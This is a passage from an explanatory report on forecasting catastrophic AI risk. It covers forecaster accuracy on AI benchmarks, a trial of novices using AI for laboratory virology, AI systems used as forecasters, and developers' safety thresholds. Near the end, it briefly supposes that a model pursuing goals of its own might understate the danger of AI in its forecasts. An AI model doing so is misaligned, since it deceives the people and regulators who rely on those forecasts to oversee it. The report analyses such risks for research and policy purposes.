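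Near-term results test only part of the reasoning behind a catastrophe forecast. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the scenarios equally likely should forecast 6%. Once she learns how fast AI has advanced, she should move to 2% or 10%. But she can't learn from the speed of progress whether 10% is right for the rapid scenario.

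### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the total as 172, presumably because it counts each date within a question separately. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

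On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
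| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because faster AI progress in general would raise all four. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3. A ratio of 3 is still a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker one.

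Earlier forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the first professional forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, which resolved in 2022, were so low that the true results fell in the far tail of the predicted range. Its author and the experts he had spoken to had also expected slower progress.

Superforecasters caught up with the experts on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but superforecasters less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On all of these questions, superforecasters expected less change than experts,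 which helped them when a technology moved slowly and hurt them when it moved fast. The two groups' similar overall accuracy may therefore depend on how many fast-moving subjects the organisers happened to include.

Two simple rules beat the individual forecasters. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

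The no-change rule would be useless for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It gives every unprecedented event a probability of zero, which earns a perfect score each year until the event happens. A forecaster who gave a well-founded 1% each year would score slightly worse until then. The rule's success points to a weakness in the 38 questions, many of which gave forecasters little chance to show that they could recognise a real danger.

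### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the resolved questions were more or less worried about the future. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

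One argument for the lower estimates is that, in the same tournament, people who were good at predicting their peers' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. The new results weaken that argument because they show no such pattern among people who were good at predicting events.

Accuracy and long-run judgement could still be related despite a correlation near zero, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a tenth of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimates of risk would appear as about 0.09, which is too small to detect among 169 people. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so a high score could come from predictions on other subjects, such as doubting that hydrogen would get cheaper.

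More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and some are more relevant to the dispute about catastrophe. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups also expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

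### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts show that the error depends on who is forecasting. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked volunteers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 421 who answered. They were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and most had at most a few years' experience in AI. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts were:

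| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
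| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers predicted test scores much more accurately than the tournament's participants had. But their task was easier, since they were forecasting about a year ahead instead of three. OpenAI also announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people on its leaderboard forecast after that announcement.

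The same article notes that people who expected AI to match humans at a later date forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected an earlier one. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't by themselves show that AI is on track to match humans in 2030, the volunteers' median date. Epoch AI explains that two people may expect the same scores but disagree about whether high scores mean that AI can do a person's job. Scoring near-term forecasts can't settle that disagreement, just as it didn't separate the worried from the unworried in the 2022 tournament.

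The volunteers also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI counts the low forecast as a failure to foresee how useful models would become in biology. However, the outcome depended on OpenAI's own classification of its models, which may be precautionary.

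Superforecasters and experts have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment under the article suggests that this result exaggerates the forecasting error. The test had only 15 such problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%.

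In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

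Superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on that question. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, two years before the experts'. Their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' since the previous summer. Superforecasters update often, and they may have revised their views because of their earlier misses on AI. Their record on questions from 2022 may therefore understate how well they would forecast AI now.

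Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks several groups by how well they predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, followed by AI experts, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he belongs to the LEAP panel and has argued since 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030. But he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and the actual score had reached 94% by September.

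Todd attributes part of his error to misjudging how scores rise. While scores on a test are still low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months predicts 10% after another year and a half, while one who expects the doubling to continue predicts 32%. Forecasters could learn to correct this mistake, and Todd says his later forecasts were better. Progress in mathematical research surprised people more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

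### A laboratory trial with novices

Forecasts of test scores help estimate the risk of an epidemic only if models that score well can also help people in practice. In an essay for METR (2026), Righetti explains that despite o3's success on virology questions, it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. He and Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial mentioned earlier to find out.

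*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

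Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. AI may have helped more with the individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the internet group. After pooling evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

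The participants' behaviour suggests why high test scores didn't lead to more completed projects. Unlike a virologist, a novice often can't recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but often bad advice on assembling DNA. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can interpret photographs of an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because novices learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. Participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

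### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts of the share who would complete all three tasks. The last column divides the AI figure by the internet figure:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
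| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists had the most relevant knowledge but did worst, possibly because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on AI's relative effect. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double.

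The differences between the groups have weak statistical support. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the experts together and found p-values of 0.73 for the internet group and 0.24 for the AI group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.065, respectively. The team also drew many random samples from the answers it had collected. Superforecasters came lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples, which is suggestive but well short of the usual 95%.

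The list of the most accurate individuals is somewhat better evidence for superforecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the top 15. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to group, ten or more superforecasters would appear in the top 15 about once in 60 times. However, the team calls the cut-off arbitrary and had tried others. All 12 questions also concerned a single trial in which few novices succeeded, so people who tend to guess low did well. Guessing low had hurt superforecasters on the mathematics olympiad.

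### How the result changed estimates of risk

The survey also produced the 0.3% median mentioned earlier for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The most accurate forecasters of the trial gave a median of 0.18%. The difference is small given how widely individual answers varied.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. That is reasonable if they think most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents, trained scientists or states.

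They also estimated the risk of an outbreak if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

These answers fit a simple model in which part of the outbreak risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays constant. If that part is s, a fivefold rise in success multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4s:

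1 + 4s = 0.7 / 0.3, so s ≈ 0.33

The tenfold rise, from 5% to 50%, gives almost the same share:

1 + 9s = 1.3 / 0.3, so s ≈ 0.37

So the forecasters answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on what novices can do. Their 1.3% is close to the 1.25% that experts in the Institute's earlier biorisk study gave for a world where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This shows that such forecasts are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are right. As with the VCT forecasts, part of the increase may reflect expectations about AI progress in general.

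Forecasters agreed with one another much more in the second survey. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. By the second survey they had seen both the trial's result and one another's answers, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence rather than conformity. They expected too much of the 2025 models and may now expect too little of later ones, since the same groups have repeatedly been surprised by how quickly AI improves.

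### Test scores and practical help

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help novices in practice. There is also economic evidence of a gap between test scores and practical effects. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far, although models did far better on tests than they had predicted. If the pattern holds, a developer should be wary of forecasts that treat a high VCT score as a sign that amateurs can make viruses.

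The trial gives good support to one part of this claim, that forecasters expected too many novices to finish the work with AI. If four of 77 people succeed, the true success rate is probably between about 2% and 13%. That range is below the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, the full sample's 27% and the virologists' 40%.

It is less certain whether the forecasters overestimated the difference AI makes, and the answer depends on how that difference is measured. In percentage points, the trial is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 to a rise of about 7. The full sample's forecast of a 15-point rise is well outside that range, and the superforecasters' forecast of an 8-point rise is just outside it. As a ratio, the range is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table above. The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, because so few people in either group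 succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A risk model can use either the percentage-point rise in success or the ratio. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's threshold for laboratory skill, a 10-point rise, although the participants had less time and worked on a different virus. But a real attacker wouldn't have the participants' fully stocked laboratory, so success rates would probably be lower, which makes a ratio easier to apply. If a novice's chance of success without AI is 0.1%, AI would have to multiply it by 71 to add 7 points. Doubling it would add only 0.1 points but would still double the number of capable novices.

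The contrast between tests and practice also rests on two different kinds of forecast. The 2022 participants predicted how good AI would become over several years, while the 2025 forecasters already knew roughly how good the models were and predicted what beginners could do with them. Someone could be bad at both tasks for unrelated reasons. People have not always overestimated practical effects, either. The AI Digest volunteers expected the three companies' revenue to reach about half its actual level, and much of that money comes from customers who find the models useful. The evidence that forecasters expect too much practical help comes mainly from beginners doing physical laboratory work.

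Other laboratory trials could test the pattern, but there are few. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where staff with no experience of this kind of work tried to insert DNA into bacteria and make them produce a small protein. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or very small, with ten or fewer participants.

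The models have changed as well. The participants mostly asked chatbots for advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves. Newer models also avoid several of the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The result is also a poor guide to how much AI would help trained biologists, who can judge its answers and already have the manual skills whose absence held the novices back.

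A repeat of the trial would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift in success from 5% to 10%. Researchers could learn more from fewer people if the main measure were progress through each stage, since many participants reach the early stages and few finish. Forecasters would then need to predict the results for each stage in advance, and how much each stage matters to the risk of an outbreak.

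## Using AI systems as forecasters

Predicting every stage of every new trial would take people a lot of time. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round expert panel usually takes three to four months. In 2026, AI systems became accurate enough on ordinary questions for researchers to start using them to forecast catastrophes.

An AI forecaster is usually a language model plus software that lets it look things up and combine several estimates. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with Cassi's competitor Preseen, estimates that an AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For a question about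 an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read the official results in Amharic.

### ForecastBench

The main evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. As Epoch AI points out, models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

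The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came top, and chance could easily explain the difference between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI had already matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, Cassi's became the first named system to rank above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

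The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Cassi's system answered different questions in later rounds. To compare the two, the Institute subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. That lead of about 0.005 is meaningful only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions.

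Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. The objection has some force, since in IARPA's tournament superforecasters in teams were far more accurate in the last week of a question than in the first. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with a superforecaster's first answer, not with what a client would get from a team over several months. However, an AI system can also update every day at little cost, so a contest with updating wouldn't necessarily favour people.

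Forecasters also saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, so they could do fairly well by copying it. Dominus converts the scores to a scale on which a permanent forecast of 50% earns 50 and higher is better:

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
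| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying market prices. There is no well-informed market price for the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so the result in the first row is a reason for caution about AI forecasts of that risk. But the basic models in that row lacked the research tools that the best systems use, and they would probably have done better with them.

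ForecastBench is a poor test of very small probabilities because the Brier score barely penalises errors about rare events. Forecasting 1% when the true risk is 0.1% worsens the expected score by less than a fiftieth of Cassi's lead, so a system could match superforecasters on this test while misjudging small risks by a factor of ten.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions resolved within months. One was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* mentions others on the price of oil and on whether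 a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship.

Unlike ForecastBench, the Cup had people and AIs compete on the same current questions. But the human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, which gave the best forecasters little financial reason to enter or to spend weeks on their answers. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares results like these to exhibition matches.

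Metaculus also compares AI systems with professional forecasters it selects. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals, and predicted that they would catch up in about six months.

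Part of the disagreement is about which AI systems to test. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a contest in late 2025, the best five systems beat the same kind of models without extra software by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software improved scores by as much as roughly nine months of model progress. Testing models without such software therefore understates how well AI can forecast. Together, these contests show that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and may be better on some kinds of questions.

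### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with no more than one model per family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

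AIRO runs every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the most important sources. The published forecast is the median of the four. AIRO counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the world's population. The first forecasts, from 10 September, were:

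| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

These AI forecasts are higher than those of LEAP's experts, who gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The AI forecasts also imply that the annual risk will grow quickly. The forecast for the first year was 0.01%, but the 2030 forecast implies an average of about 0.14% a year for the rest of the decade, and the 2050 forecast implies almost 0.3% a year after that.

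For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts averaged 6% and each lay between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore well below the other three. The highest and lowest estimates came from different companies, but two developers built all four models, which limits how independent the estimates can be.

By 23 September, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) was reporting a figure of less than 5% for 2050. New information could explain the fall, but so could a change in the models or random variation in their answers. To interpret weekly changes, a reader would need to know how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times on the same day.

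AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their users' intentions. One of its severity levels is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Damage alone can meet that threshold, so AIRO's epidemic figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% and 1.5% from the biorisk study, which counted only deaths. Harford sees the inclusion of smaller harms as an advantage, since people can observe them and may learn something about the larger ones. But in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so knowing which model forecasts small incidents well may not help us decide which to believe about 2050.

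### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO can also show how faster AI progress would change the models' risk forecasts. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months. In September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again, assuming that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

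An analyst can check whether such answers are consistent. If 0.67% is typical of the half of futures with faster progress, the slower half must average about 0.27%, because the two halves have to average 0.47%. An answer of 0.4% for the slower half would be inconsistent with the other two figures. AI models are well suited to this kind of check because they can answer hundreds of linked questions without the fatigue that would affect a human forecaster.

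Consistent answers can still be wrong. When the Institute tested AI forecasters in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and did not seem to fully understand them. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test, but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. They also find that a model told to assume fast AI progress tends to raise its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. The factor of 1.42 could partly result from this tendency.

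A conditional forecast can be accurate without showing what the condition causes. The Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to test whether AI can tell conditional forecasts from causal ones. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the true effect of the change, then compare that effect with the AI's forecast.

AI forecasters may also share people's tendency to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but most of the earlier misses were also underestimates.

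### Simulated expert panels

Researchers also use AI to estimate individual numbers in a risk model, as SaferAI did in most of its cyberattack scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* tests this with panels of five simulated specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. All five are the same language model with different instructions. They answer in rounds, following the Delphi method, and another copy of the model summarises their answers between rounds.

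The first test used known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, while guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' estimates were no better than noise on two of the three benchmarks, so the accuracy came from knowing something about the agents. This task is easier than estimating the risk of an epidemic because the panel had closely related results to work from. On one benchmark, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the others.

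The second test compared simulated panels with human ones. In the malware survey described earlier, two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. On ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. Errors in those quantities change the final risk as much as errors in the chance of success.

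One disagreement came from the wording of a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid a ransom, and those who did paid $550,000. The question was about those who paid, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures, which gave the average over all victims, about $165,000. The researchers found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panel again, which removed most of the gap. Reconvening a human panel to fix one question would have been much harder.

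The panels' estimates also differed from those of human experts on distant events. They put the sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

A simulated panel has much less variety than a human one. On the ransomware questions, estimates from simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after they saw the summary. Estimates from the same expert running on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Telling all five experts to act as superforecasters changed the malware estimates by an average of 3 points or less. An analyst therefore learns more from adding a second model than from adding more simulated experts, and close agreement within a panel doesn't show that the estimate is precise.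 In the test with known answers, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

### Borrowed opinions

Different models may also agree too closely because they learn from much of the same text. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls, and choices that developers made in training.

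Shared errors limit the benefit of consulting more models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging 241 reduces it by about 10%. If the errors were independent, averaging four would halve it. AIRO's models also search the web, where they can find the Institute's surveys and other published estimates. Their agreement with human forecasters is therefore weak evidence that either group is right.

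Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. A simple echo might not produce this difference. It would make sense if capable models had some information about their own abilities, and there is some evidence that they do, since language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly. But price is only a rough guide to capability, and expensive models may also have been trained differently or on more of the literature on AI risk. The answers were also noisy. Only about half of the variation between single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, though averaging five answers raised this share to 85%.

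A model may also give biased forecasts about the danger of systems like itself, because its developer shapes how it talks about AI and has a commercial interest in the answer. This conflict of interest would become more serious if regulators used automated forecasts as a legal trigger, as Abaluck proposes, since a developer could then benefit from training its models to give lower numbers. A model pursuing goals of its own might also have a reason to understate the risk. Neither possibility justifies assuming that current forecasts are too low.

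Researchers could test for some of these influences. Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates and seeing whether it still gives a similar figure. Researchers could also give models the same evidence about a fictional technology and about AI, and check whether the models judge both by the same standard.

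## Setting a threshold from a forecast

A developer needs a rule for acting on a forecast, whether it comes from people or from AI. If a panel concludes that a release would add one percentage point to the annual risk of a deadly epidemic, someone has to decide whether that is too much. OpenAI's published frameworks contain no such limit, and Koessler and colleagues found no clear one at other leading developers in 2024.

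### What developers do now

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each field, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it could create a new kind of danger. For example, a model is Critical if, given laboratory equipment, it can complete every step of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

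Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a given capability level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs those results with other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework doesn't require anyone to state a probability. It describes the danger at the High level in biology as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which could mean a rise from 0.3% a year to 0.6% or 3%.

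Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also provides for Risk Reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. It was the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic (2026) says an earlier revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat more closely. That may well have been an improvement, but a company that can rewrite its threshold at any time could do so when a model is about to cross it.

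Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links capability levels to safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found one early promise from Google that resembled a risk threshold. In 2018, the company said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this very vague because it depends on how Google measures the benefits and risks.

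OpenAI's frameworks allow it to consult outside experts but don't require it to, and they don't define a role for forecasters. OpenAI did recruit people with strong records in forecasting competitions before it released GPT-4, according to the model's March 2023 system card. It asked them to predict how the release would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that competition would speed up AI development and lower safety standards. They expected that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would publicising the model more quietly. Forecasts about how to release a model are close to what a developer needs, but these were about competition rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

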